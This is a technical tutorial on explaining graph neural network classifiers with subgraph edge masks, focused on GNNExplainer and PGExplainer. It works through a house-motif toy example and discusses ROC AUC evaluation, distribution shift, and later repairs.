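# Subgraph explanations of graph classifiers and their scoring by ROC AUC

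## Graph classifiers and what a subgraph explanation is

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In an online discussion, the nodes are users and the edges are replies. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. It is a graph classifier if it assigns one label to the whole graph, such as "mutagenic" to a molecule. The label alone doesn't show which nodes and edges produced it. A subgraph explanation is a small part of the input graph that is meant to show this. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, described what they called the first general method for producing such explanations.

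Software usually represents a graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of the feature matrix holds what the dataset records about one node, such as the chemical element of an atom.

A graph with 25 nodes and 26 edges can serve as an example for nearly everything that follows. Five of the nodes form a "house", a square with a triangular roof, which has 6 edges. The other 20 nodes form a tree, a connected graph without closed loops, which has 19 edges. One more edge joins the house to the tree, so 20 edges lie outside the house.

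```
      a
     / \
    b---c
    |   |
    d---e --- tree (20 nodes, 19 edges)
```

All nodes have the same features, so only the edges can distinguish the classes. Graphs in the class "house" contain a house, and graphs in the class "ring" contain a plain ring of five nodes instead. The small planted pattern is called the motif, and the tree is called the base graph. Ying and colleagues planted the same five-node house in some of their test graphs.

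### Message passing and pooling

Ying and colleagues divide each layer of a GNN into three steps. Let h_i be node i's vector at the start of a layer. In the first layer, h_i is the node's row of the feature matrix.

1. Message: for two joined nodes i and j, the network computes m_ij = MSG(h_i, h_j, r_ij), where r_ij describes the relation between them, such as the type of bond.
2. Aggregate: each node combines the messages from its neighbours N(i) into one vector, M_i = AGG({m_ij : j in N(i)}), for example by adding them up.
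3. Update: the node's new vector is UPDATE(M_i, h_i), a learned nonlinear function of the combined message and the old vector.

The order of a node's neighbours does not affect the result, and every node uses the same functions. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that these two properties allow one trained network to process graphs of any size and shape.

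In a simplified GNN, every node starts with the number 1, each message is the neighbour's number, and each layer replaces a node's number with the sum of the messages it receives. After one layer, each node holds its number of neighbours, which is 2 for node a and 3 for b and c. After two layers, node a holds 3 + 3 = 6. Deleting the edge between b and c turns the house into a ring, and node a then ends at 4 instead of 6, even though that edge was not attached to a. A real GNN uses vectors instead of single numbers and learns its functions from labelled graphs, but information about the structure spreads in the same way, one edge further with each layer.

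The network pools the 25 node vectors to produce one label. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. The network takes the mean, maximum or sum of the vectors over all nodes, and an ordinary neural network maps the resulting single vector to the label.

Node classification has no such pooling. The final network takes each node's vector separately and returns a label for that node, such as "roof" or "floor". In a GNN with ℓ layers, a node's vector depends only on the nodes at most ℓ edges away, a region that *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) calls the inference subgraph. In the two-layer toy network above, the tree has no influence on node a because its nearest node is three edges away. An explanation of a node's label therefore tends to be one small connected piece around that node.

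Pooling removes this restriction. Every node's vector enters the pool, so every edge of the graph can affect the label, and pieces far apart can matter jointly. Ying and colleagues therefore note that the explanation of a graph's label need not be connected. When the application needs a connected explanation, such as a functional group in chemistry, they suggest keeping the largest connected piece. However, if a molecule's label depends on two groups at opposite ends, this step discards one of them. The search also gets larger, since all 26 edges of the example are now candidates, which gives about 67 million subsets.

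### Explainers and edge masks

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) defines an explainer as a function that assigns to each input a part of that input. Many graph explainers find this part using an edge mask, which gives each edge a number. A soft mask has values between 0 and 1, with higher values for edges that matter more to the prediction. A hard mask has only the values 0 and 1, so it selects a subgraph. Turning a soft mask into a hard one requires a thresholding rule, such as keeping every edge above 0.5 or keeping the six highest. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) applies common thresholding rules because raw importance values from different models are hard to compare.

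Here are three explanations of the example graph, for a classifier that does respond to the house.

| Explanation | House edges (of 6) | Other edges (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 0 |
| Oversized | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong | 0 | 6 |

The good and the oversized explanation may come from the same soft mask. If the house edges have the six highest scores, keeping the top six edges gives exactly the house, while keeping the top fourteen also includes many tree edges. The choice of threshold can therefore affect how good an explainer looks. ROC AUC, the usual score for comparing a mask with the known motif, doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on how the edges rank. If the six tree edges in the wrong explanation outrank every house edge, no threshold will separate the house from the tree.

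### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, stable

A subgraph is sufficient if the classifier still gives the same prediction when it receives that subgraph alone. The house and the oversized explanation are both sufficient. The whole graph is always sufficient, but it is useless as an explanation. Weinbauer and colleagues call this property deletion sufficiency and contrast it with a stronger one, under which every graph that contains the subgraph must have the same label. The house has the stronger property because no ring graph contains a house. The ring lacks it because adding the missing edge between b and c to any ring graph produces a graph that still contains the ring but belongs to the class "house". No part of a ring graph can guarantee the label "ring", since the entire ring graph is contained in a house graph.

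This also happens in real data. In MUTAG, a standard set of molecules labeled for mutagenicity, Weinbauer and colleagues found that 25 of 183 molecules are subgraphs of a molecule with the opposite label. In practice, tests mostly check only the weaker property, which is what "sufficient" means below. This property can be very weak. For example, a single node is sufficient for the class of graphs without closed loops, because every subgraph of such a graph also has no loops.

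A subgraph is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. In the example, the edge between b and c is necessary on its own, because removing it turns the house into a ring. The six tree edges of the wrong explanation are not necessary, because removing them leaves the house intact and the prediction unchanged. The oversized explanation passed the previous test and also passes this one, because removing it removes the house.

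Minimality rules out the oversized explanation. A minimal subgraph is sufficient for the prediction, and removing any more of it changes the prediction. The fourteen-edge explanation is not minimal, because its eight surplus tree edges can be removed without changing the prediction. Whether the house is minimal depends on the classifier. If the network responds to triangles, the three roof edges are enough, and the minimal subgraph has half the motif's edges.

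Stability can refer to the prediction or to the explanation. Prediction stability means that the classifier's prediction stays the same when everything outside the subgraph is perturbed, for instance by rewiring the tree but not the house. Explanation stability means that the explainer returns nearly the same edges when it runs again with another random seed, or on a graph with one extra tree edge. Kosan and colleagues measure explanation stability by the overlap between the two sets of edges, while Proszewska and Siddharth call it robustness when the input changes and consistency when the random initialisation changes. An explainer that always returned the same six tree edges would have perfect explanation stability but would be useless.

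### Plausible and faithful

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the ground-truth subgraph, the edges that the dataset's makers declare to be the correct answer (in the example, the house). Faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier actually uses. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness by perturbing the rest of the graph to test sufficiency and perturbing the explanation to test necessity. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two results, which is near zero if either result is.

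The example shows that an explanation can be perfectly plausible and still unfaithful. In the toy network with a single layer, each node ends up holding its number of neighbours. Adding up all the nodes gives twice the number of edges, 52 for a house graph and 50 for a ring graph, which has one edge fewer. A classifier that outputs "house" whenever the total exceeds 51 labels every graph correctly without using the shape of the house. All 26 edges of a house graph contribute equally, and deleting any one of them, in the house or in the tree, flips the label. An explainer that returned the six house edges would get a perfect score for plausibility, but those edges alone give a total of 12, which the classifier labels "ring".

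### What people use the subgraphs for

In chemistry, researchers hope the subgraph will correspond to something a chemist can recognise. When Ying and colleagues explained a classifier of mutagenic molecules, their method picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic. This agreement with known chemistry is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence that the explanation is plausible.

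The other main use is debugging. A classifier can reach high accuracy through a shortcut, a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but does not cause it. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, looked for shortcuts in six GNN architectures that predict how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. Their graphs had edges within the protein, within the ligand, and between the two, with the last kind representing the interaction. For each prediction, they counted how many of the 25 most important edges were of each kind. Interaction edges should have dominated if the networks had learned how binding works, but the results suggested that memorised ligands strongly influenced the predictions. University of Bonn's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the press release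 on the work, compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count but was responding to its owner's face. The paper is more measured, reporting that some of the architectures gave more weight to interactions when the predicted binding was strong.

In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted a shortcut in the training data. They attached one of two motifs to random graphs of 50 nodes and, in the training graphs only, added a purple node for one label and a cyan node for the other. On test graphs without the coloured nodes, four GNN architectures scored between 51% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers then trained the networks with an extra penalty for sensitivity to nodes outside the motif, and accuracy rose to between 71% and 74%. These averages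 had standard deviations of around 20 points across five random seeds, so the penalty clearly did not work every time.

### Explanations built in and explanations after the fact

A self-explaining network produces the subgraph itself. Its built-in extractor computes an edge mask, and its classifier predicts from the masked graph. The prediction comes from the displayed subgraph, but this does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing models often return a different mask when they receive their own explanation as a new input. On datasets with human annotations, the changes fall mainly on unimportant edges, which makes the inconsistency less serious but still leaves some doubt about what the first mask meant.

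Post-hoc explainers analyze a trained classifier without changing it. They can run it on altered versions of the graph, or use its gradients, to find which edges the output depends on. They therefore work on networks that weren't designed to be explained, but the explanation comes from a separate procedure with its own objective, settings and failure modes. GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer that learns a new mask for each prediction.

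## GNNExplainer: learning an edge mask for one prediction

GNNExplainer takes a trained classifier and one graph, and looks for a small subgraph that keeps the classifier confident. Ying and colleagues express this goal through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y and a subgraph G_S, they maximise

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S).

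H stands for entropy. For a two-class prediction with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 for an even split and close to 0 for a near-certain prediction. The first term, H(Y), depends only on the classifier, and training is over, so it is a constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore amounts to minimising the second term, the uncertainty that remains when the classifier receives only the subgraph:

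H(Y | G = G_S) = −E[log P(Y | G = G_S)].

Low entropy does not guarantee the right label. If a subgraph of the example graph contains the house without the edge between b and c, a good classifier confidently labels it a "ring", and the entropy is just as low. The practical version of the loss corrects this. Ying and colleagues also limit the subgraph's size to K_M, because otherwise the whole graph would often be an acceptable answer.

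### From subsets to fractional edges

Trying every subgraph is rarely possible, because a graph with M edges has 2^M candidates (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*). A computer could still search the 26-edge example, especially with the size fixed at six edges, which leaves 230,230 subsets. But a graph with 700 edges has more than 10^210 candidates.

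Ying and colleagues choose edge probabilities instead of a single subgraph. Each edge stays in the subgraph independently with its own probability, and the task is to find the probabilities that minimise the average entropy over random subgraphs. Computing that average would mean running the classifier on many random subgraphs, so they simplify by running it once on the average subgraph, where each edge's weight is its probability. In symbols, H(Y | G = E[G_S]) replaces E[H(Y | G = G_S)].

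These two quantities can differ greatly. If each of the six house edges has probability 0.9, all six appear together in only 53% of random subgraphs (0.9^6), but the average subgraph contains all six, each at weight 0.9.

Ying and colleagues justify the swap with Jensen's inequality. They assume that the entropy is a convex function of the edge weights, and they call the new objective an upper bound on the old one. But a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values, so the new objective is a lower bound, and making it small would not guarantee that the original is small. They also acknowledge that neural networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption, so neither bound is guaranteed. The support for the swap is empirical, as they found that with suitable penalties it often led to good explanations.

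### The mask and its loss

The method stores an unrestricted number for each edge in a matrix M. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns each number into a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier then runs on A ⊙ σ(M), the adjacency matrix A multiplied entry by entry by these weights. Pairs of nodes without an edge stay unconnected because their entry in A is 0. In a network that adds up messages, an edge of weight 0.3 passes on 30% of its message.

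The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy, −log P(Y = y | A ⊙ σ(M), X), where y is the label to explain and X is the feature matrix. It is small only if the model gives y a high probability on the masked graph, so a mask that makes the model confidently predict "ring" no longer counts as an explanation of "house".

Two penalties push the mask towards a small, clear-cut subgraph. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write out the loss that popular implementations use. With ω_e for the weight of edge e, it is

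loss = cross-entropy + α · (sum of all ω_e) + β · (mean over edges of −ω_e ln ω_e − (1 − ω_e) ln(1 − ω_e)).

The size penalty adds α to the loss for each unit of edge weight. The entropy penalty is highest at weight ½ and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Common defaults are α = 0.005 and β = 1. Ying and colleagues minimise the loss over 100 to 300 rounds of gradient descent, keeping the classifier fixed and updating only M.

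### One gradient step on the example

A formula can stand in for the trained network. Suppose that the score for "house" depends only on the triangle in the roof:

z = 8 · ω_ab · ω_ac · ω_bc − 4, with P(house) = σ(z).

When all edges have weight 1, z is 4 and P(house) is 0.98. When any roof edge is missing, z is −4 and P(house) is 0.02, so the formula classifies houses and rings correctly.

GNNExplainer's weights start near ½. With every weight at exactly ½, the product of the three roof weights is 1/8, z is −3 and P(house) is 0.047. So even before the mask is trained, it changes the classifier's prediction from "house" with 98% confidence to "ring" with 95% confidence.

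Raising one roof edge's weight raises z at a rate of 8 · ½ · ½ = 2, which changes the cross-entropy at a rate of −(1 − 0.047) · 2 = −1.905. The size penalty adds 0.005 to this gradient, and the entropy penalty adds nothing because its slope at ½ is zero. The other 23 edges do not affect z, so only the size penalty contributes to their gradients. The sigmoid's slope here is ¼, so a descent step of size 1 subtracts a quarter of each edge's gradient from its entry in M.

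| Edges | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 roof edges | 0.5000 | −1.900 | 0.6166 |
| 3 other house edges | 0.5000 | +0.005 | 0.4997 |
| 20 remaining edges | 0.5000 | +0.005 | 0.4997 |

P(house) rises from 0.047 to 0.107. Further steps push the mask values of the roof edges towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The triangle alone has a cross-entropy of 0.018 and a size penalty of 0.015. The full graph has the same cross-entropy but a size penalty of 0.130.

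The entropy penalty also acts from the second step on. He and colleagues show that it mostly speeds up each weight's movement in the direction of its first step. This helps the roof edges, but it can also raise the weights of edges that the classifier ignores. In practice, the starting weights are random numbers around ½. With 26 edges and the default settings, the entropy penalty outweighs the size penalty on any ignored edge that starts above about 0.53. A tree edge that starts at 0.55 therefore drifts towards 1, which is one way the random seed affects the explanation.

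Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves. If all three roof weights have fallen to 0, restoring one edge does not bring back the triangle, so the cross-entropy does not change and the size penalty keeps all three weights at 0. The loss at this point is about 4.02, compared with 0.03 for the triangle.

### Node features and the final threshold

GNNExplainer can learn a second mask, F, over the columns of the feature matrix. Simply multiplying a feature by 0 would be a poor test of its importance. If the feature's value is already 0, nothing changes, and the method would overlook it even if the classifier relies on that 0. Ying and colleagues instead replace a masked feature with a random value Z drawn from the values it takes in the data:

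X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F.

This formula keeps the original value X_S where F is 1 and uses the random value where F is 0. Gradients can pass through it, so the method learns F and M together. On a mutagenic molecule, the feature mask highlighted carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen.

To turn the soft edge mask into a subgraph, Ying and colleagues find the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size K_M. They keep all edges tied at the threshold and, when explaining a graph's label, take only the largest connected component.

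The user has to choose K_M by hand, and the wrong choice distorts the result. In the example, the classifier uses only the triangle, which has three of the house's six edges. If the user sets K_M = 6 to match the whole house, the search has to lower the threshold until at least three edges that the classifier ignores are attached to the triangle, and tiny differences between near-zero weights decide which ones. With K_M = 2, the triangle would be missing an edge.

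When explaining graph labels, the loss does not force the selected edges to form a connected subgraph. Keeping only the largest connected component can leave a subgraph that is no longer sufficient for the prediction.

### The original experiments

The main tests of GNNExplainer in 2019 used four synthetic node classification tasks: BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. In each, motifs planted in a larger graph help determine the node labels. Ying and colleagues treated recovering a motif as binary classification of edges. Edges in the motif were the positives, all others were the negatives, and the explainer's weights were the scores. Later work uses the same framework to evaluate explainers with ROC AUC.

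One baseline scored each edge by the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. The other used attention weights, which some GNNs learn in order to weight each neighbour's contribution. GNNExplainer's accuracy was 17.1% higher than the baselines' on average, and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid, the hardest task. But the attention baseline required a separately trained network, so that comparison partly reflects differences between classifiers. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists AUCs for GNNExplainer of 0.925, 0.836, 0.948 and 0.875 on the four tasks, in the order above.

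Ying and colleagues set K_M to the size of the ground truth on the synthetic data, and to 10 on the real data, where they had no ground truth. K_M does not affect a score based on the ranking of all edges, but the subgraphs they illustrate for the synthetic data are roughly the right size because they chose K_M to match.

GNNExplainer's reported results for graph classification were only qualitative. They came from two datasets, a version of MUTAG with 4,337 molecules, much larger than the version mentioned earlier, and REDDIT-BINARY, which contains 2,000 online discussion threads. In question-and-answer threads, the explanations showed two or three users connected to many others, which fits a few experts answering many questions. The explanations for ordinary discussions were more tree-like. These examples show that the method can find sensible structures in a graph classifier's input, but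 not how often it does.

GNNExplainer scored much worse in later tests. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues tested it on BA-2motifs. Each graph in this dataset contains either a house or a five-node ring, as in the running example. They trained the classifier and the explainer from scratch with each of ten random seeds. GNNExplainer's mean AUC was 0.515, barely above the 0.5 that random scores would give. On four molecular datasets, its mean AUC ranged from 0.604 to 0.707.

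### Edges the classifier never saw in training

One possible cause is the soft mask. The classifier learned from graphs in which each edge is either present or absent, but during optimisation it receives edges with weights such as 0.5 or 0.3. This mismatch between training inputs and later inputs, called distribution shift, can make predictions and gradients unreliable.

The edge-counting classifier from the previous section is an extreme case. It outputs "house" when twice the total edge weight exceeds 51. Lowering every weight from 1 to 0.98 reduces the doubled total from 52 to 50.96 and flips the label, although every edge is still present.

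Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real network. They gave all motif edges in BA-2motifs one weight and all other edges another, and varied both. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. In one graph, weights of 0.9 on the motif and 0.3 elsewhere caused a misclassification, even though this mask ranks every edge correctly. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) refers to an "introduced evidence" problem with soft masks and notes that nearly discrete masks reduce it.

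GNNExplainer largely follows the signs of the gradients. He and colleagues prove that if raising an edge's weight increases the class score at every point between 0 and 1, the best weight under the mutual-information objective is 1. If raising the weight always decreases the score, the best weight is 0. On a one-layer linear network, GNNExplainer's masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would mean identical up to scale) with a rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient. Edges that are evidence against the label therefore end up with weights near 0, as irrelevant edges do, so the mask can't be used to distinguish them.

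In the node classifiers that He and colleagues tested on real data, the gradient for most edges kept the same sign as the edge weight went from 0 to 1. In graph classifiers, almost all edge gradients changed sign within that range. A gradient at weight ½ may therefore have the wrong sign for deciding whether to keep or delete the edge.

Thresholding the mask can also change the classifier's output. *RISE* (Qu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of the final subgraph by the sum of two terms. GNNExplainer minimises the first, the loss on the soft-masked graph, but does not minimise the second, the difference between the classifier's outputs on the soft-masked and hard-masked graphs. The bound requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error, but the outputs can also differ when the loss is cross-entropy. In the roof example, weights of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 give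 P(house) = 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 removes the third edge, and P(house) drops to 0.02.

The entropy penalty is meant to narrow this gap, although Qu and colleagues note that it competes with the main objective and needs careful tuning. Ying and colleagues report using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam typically changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. Over 300 steps, a mask weight that starts at ½ would reach only about 0.57, so the mask would still be very soft when the threshold is applied.

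### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues adapt the classifier to the mask. They run an explainer on the original network and mark its highest-scored edges. They then copy the training graphs and assign random edge weights, drawn from a distribution with a high mean for the marked edges and one with a low mean for the others. They train a second network, the surrogate, on both the original and the weighted graphs, and run the explainer again on the surrogate. They repeat the process for up to three rounds, marking fewer edges each time.

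The surrogate classified weighted graphs more accurately, but this barely helped GNNExplainer. Its mean AUC on BA-2motifs rose from 0.515 to 0.528, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 in both cases. On Benzene, one of the molecular datasets, it fell from 0.604 to 0.595. PGExplainer, which trains a shared network to produce masks, gained more on BA-2motifs, from 0.672 to 0.758. Distribution shift therefore matters, but it probably isn't the main reason for GNNExplainer's near-random result.

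An explanation of the surrogate may also not be faithful to the original network. The two networks agreed on 93.5% of test predictions for BA-2motifs but only 80.3% for MUTAG. Chen and colleagues prove that they share an explanation if both are close to the best achievable accuracy and the task has a unique, stable explanation, but those conditions are hard to check on real molecules.

A different repair leaves the classifier unchanged and gives it only hard masks. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) does this with a straight-through estimator. The forward pass sets every edge with an importance above 0.5 to 1 and every other edge to 0, so the classifier receives an ordinary graph. The backward pass computes the gradient as if the threshold were not there. The paper calls this a heuristic because the result is not the true gradient of the thresholded function. The gradient can also vanish. In the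 roof example, once two of the three edges are off, switching any single edge does not change the output, and the classifier provides no gradient for any of them.

Two methods from 2026 use the soft mask only to rank the edges and then test actual subgraphs. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) keeps the highest-ranked edge, then the top two, and so on, stopping at the first subgraph that retains the label and a set share of the original confidence. In the roof example, this would return exactly the triangle if its edges ranked highest, with no need to choose K_M. If a tree edge ranked second, the result would have four edges, because the search adds edges strictly in ranked order. Across five molecular datasets, the successful masks kept between 8.6% and 15.5% of the edges on average. The explanations are larger than these figures suggest, because the method keeps all atoms and their features, so the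 classifier can use every atom even when the mask has only one edge.

*RACE* (2026) applies the same check to the opposite task, finding deletions that change a prediction. It removes edges in batches according to the learned ranking and runs the classifier on the actual graph after each batch. It then restores any deleted edges it can without undoing the change.

For molecules represented in three dimensions, Qu and colleagues learn one radius per atom instead of a weight for each edge. In these graphs, an edge joins any two atoms within a cut-off distance, so there are far more edges than chemical bonds. The method keeps only the edges shorter than the learned radius. In ethane, it gave a carbon atom a radius of 1.532 ångströms, just above the carbon–carbon bond length of 1.530, and the explanation contained only the chemical bonds. Learning the radii still requires a smooth approximation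 to the radius cut-off, and the method works only when distance determines the edges.

### A new optimisation for every graph

GNNExplainer also learns each mask from scratch, so what it learns about an NO₂ group in one molecule does not help it find the same group in the next. At 300 steps per graph, explaining all 4,337 molecules in the larger version of MUTAG takes about 1.3 million forward and backward passes through the classifier.

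To combine explanations from several instances of a class, Ying and colleagues align the subgraphs with a reference and take the median of the aligned adjacency matrices as a prototype. They used ten instances in their experiments. The prototype can reveal a shared pattern, but every instance still needs its own optimisation, and the subgraphs are difficult to align when they vary. Luo and colleagues considered this much computation impractical for large collections and trained a single network to produce the masks instead.

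## PGExplainer: training one network to explain many graphs

PGExplainer also gives every edge a score, but the scores come from a small neural network that Luo and colleagues train once, on many graphs. After training, this network can score the edges of a new graph straight away. The classifier stays fixed throughout. Training works as follows:

1. The classifier runs once on every original graph, and PGExplainer stores its node vectors and predicted probabilities.
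2. The scoring network turns the vectors of each edge's two end nodes into a score for that edge.
3. PGExplainer uses the scores to draw random soft subgraphs of each graph.
4. The classifier runs on these subgraphs, and the loss compares its new predictions with the original ones.
5. Gradient descent updates the scoring network, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

### Edges as independent coin flips

Luo and colleagues keep GNNExplainer's objective and its assumption that edges are independent, which makes the explanation a Gilbert random graph. If the edge between nodes i and j appears with probability θ_ij, the probability of a subgraph is the product of θ_ij over every edge it contains and 1 − θ_ij over every edge it omits.

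Independent coins cannot represent every useful distribution. Suppose a molecule has two NO₂ groups, each with two bonds, and either group is enough for the prediction. No set of independent coins can select exactly one group in every draw while sometimes choosing the first and sometimes the second. With all four bonds at probability ½, at least one group is complete in only 44% of draws. The coins can still select the same group every time, or both groups every time.

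GNNExplainer runs the classifier on the average subgraph. PGExplainer samples subgraphs instead, which brings its loss closer to the average loss over subgraphs, which both methods are meant to minimise. But a draw of 0 or 1 gives no useful gradient, because a small change in θ, such as from 0.70 to 0.71, usually leaves the drawn edge unchanged.

### The binary concrete relaxation

The binary concrete distribution replaces the coin's two outcomes with a number between 0 and 1. For each edge, PGExplainer draws ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the weight

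ê_ij = σ((ln ε − ln(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ).

The score ω_ij is the log-odds of including the edge, ln(θ_ij / (1 − θ_ij)), and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches 0, the weight approaches a random value that is 1 with probability θ_ij and 0 otherwise. All the randomness comes from ε, which does not depend on the scoring network, so gradients can pass through the formula to ω_ij.

In the two-layer toy network above, nodes a and b of the house have final values of 6 and 7. We replace the scoring network with the simple rule ω_ij = 0.5 · z_i + 0.5 · z_j − 5.5, where z_i is node i's final value. The edge between a and b then has a score of 1, or an inclusion probability of 0.73. If the random draw is ε = 0.6, the noise term is ln 0.6 − ln 0.4 = 0.405. At temperature 2, the edge's weight is σ((1 + 0.405) / 2) = 0.669.

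| Temperature | Weight if ε = 0.6 | Weight if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.452 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.021 |

The weight exceeds ½ whenever ε is above 0.27, which happens in 73% of draws at any temperature. The temperature affects how far the weight lies from ½ and the weight's gradient with respect to the score. This gradient is ê(1 − ê)/τ, which for ε = 0.6 is 0.11 at temperature 2 but 0.000008 at temperature 0.1.

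This is why Luo and colleagues found that fairly high temperatures worked well. They lowered τ from 5 to 2 during training. But even at τ = 2, 90% of the weights for this edge fall between 0.27 and 0.88, so PGExplainer shares GNNExplainer's distribution-shift problem.

The random draws seem to help. In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, a later, longer version of the paper, Luo, Zhao and colleagues narrowed the range of ε until no randomness remained. Sampling improved the explanations at every noise level they tried on MUTAG, but only at some levels on Tree-Cycles.

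### The scoring network, the loss and the penalties

For graph classification, the score is

ω_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j]),

where [z_i ; z_j] is the two node vectors joined end to end and MLP is an ordinary neural network, here with one hidden layer. For node classification, the input also includes the vector of the node whose label needs explaining, since an edge can matter to one node and not to another. With node vectors of length 20 and 64 hidden units, the graph version has 2,689 parameters, however many graphs it explains. GNNExplainer needs a new parameter for every edge of every graph.

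The loss adds up the cross-entropy over graphs i, sampled subgraphs k and classes c:

loss = −Σ_i Σ_k Σ_c P(Y = c | G_i) · log P(Y = c | Ĝ_i,k).

G_i is an original graph and Ĝ_i,k is one of its soft subgraphs. The target is the classifier's full set of probabilities for G_i. If the classifier gives a graph a 70% chance of being a "house", the loss is lowest when the subgraph also gets 70%, whereas GNNExplainer's loss would keep pushing the subgraph's probability towards 100%.

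As in GNNExplainer, a size penalty and an entropy penalty encourage small, clear-cut masks. Luo and colleagues write the size penalty as the sum of the absolute scores |ω_ij|. As written, this sum is smallest when every score is 0, which gives each edge an inclusion probability of ½ instead of producing an empty subgraph. Penalizing the weights ê_ij would encourage smaller masks, as intended.

They also propose two optional penalties. The budget penalty is max(0, Σ ê_ij − B), which is zero until the total weight exceeds a chosen budget B. With B = 6, a total weight of 8.5 costs 2.5. The connectivity penalty applies to pairs of edges that share a node:

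H(ê_ij, ê_ik) = −[(1 − ê_ij) ln(1 − ê_ik) + ê_ij ln ê_ik].

The penalty is 0.33 for two adjacent edges with weights of 0.9, and 2.08 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This favours connected explanations, but it also penalises the correct answer at the motif's border. In the example, the edge into the tree shares node e with two house edges and should have a different weight from them.

The main experiments used neither optional penalty. In a separate test in the longer version, the connectivity penalty reduced the average number of connected pieces from 1.62 to 1.50, a modest change given that the ideal was 1.

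### The results of 2020

Luo and colleagues reused the four node classification tasks from the GNNExplainer paper and added two graph classification tasks. For the first, they built BA-2motifs, a dataset of 1,000 graphs that average 25 nodes. The second used the larger version of MUTAG, where they treated NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the ground truth and scored only the mutagenic molecules. The table gives ROC AUC, with the best of the gradient and attention methods in the second column.

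| Dataset | Best other baseline | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Reported gain | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 4.1% | 59× |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.945 | 13.0% | 29× |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.987 | 4.1% | 108× |
| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.907 | 3.7% | 106× |
| BA-2motifs | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.926 | 24.7% | 12× |
| MUTAG | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.873 | 11.5% | 42× |

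PGExplainer's best-known result, a 24.7% gain on BA-2motifs, is relative to GNNExplainer. A gradient method did better than GNNExplainer on that dataset, and PGExplainer's gain over that method is 19.8%. The reported 11.5% gain on MUTAG is relative to the strongest baseline.

The scores also depend heavily on the classifier. In the longer version, Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a standard graph convolutional network (GCN), using code from an independent replication of PGExplainer. PGExplainer's AUC fell to 0.566 on BA-2motifs and 0.843 on MUTAG, although the GCN classified 95% of the BA-2motifs test graphs correctly. GNNExplainer's AUC fell to 0.498 on BA-2motifs and 0.587 on MUTAG, so PGExplainer still scored higher on both datasets.

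### What shared parameters buy and what they cost

Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph with E edges in time proportional to E, while GNNExplainer needs time proportional to T · E, where T is its number of optimisation rounds. The speed-ups in the table compare GNNExplainer's full optimisation time with PGExplainer's time after training. The 108-fold speed-up comes from a node classification task, and the speed-ups on the two graph classification tasks were 12-fold and 42-fold.

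In the longer version of the paper, PGExplainer's time including training is about 10 seconds for BA-2motifs and 43 seconds for MUTAG. At the reported speeds, it becomes the faster method overall after about 12 graphs on BA-2motifs and 107 on MUTAG. It may not need many training examples, since Luo and colleagues got fairly good results from a handful, and AUC rose and varied less as they added more.

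Training on many graphs can also improve the explanations. Carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they do not separate the classes. In Luo and colleagues' MUTAG example, GNNExplainer highlighted the rings and part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer highlighted both NO₂ groups.

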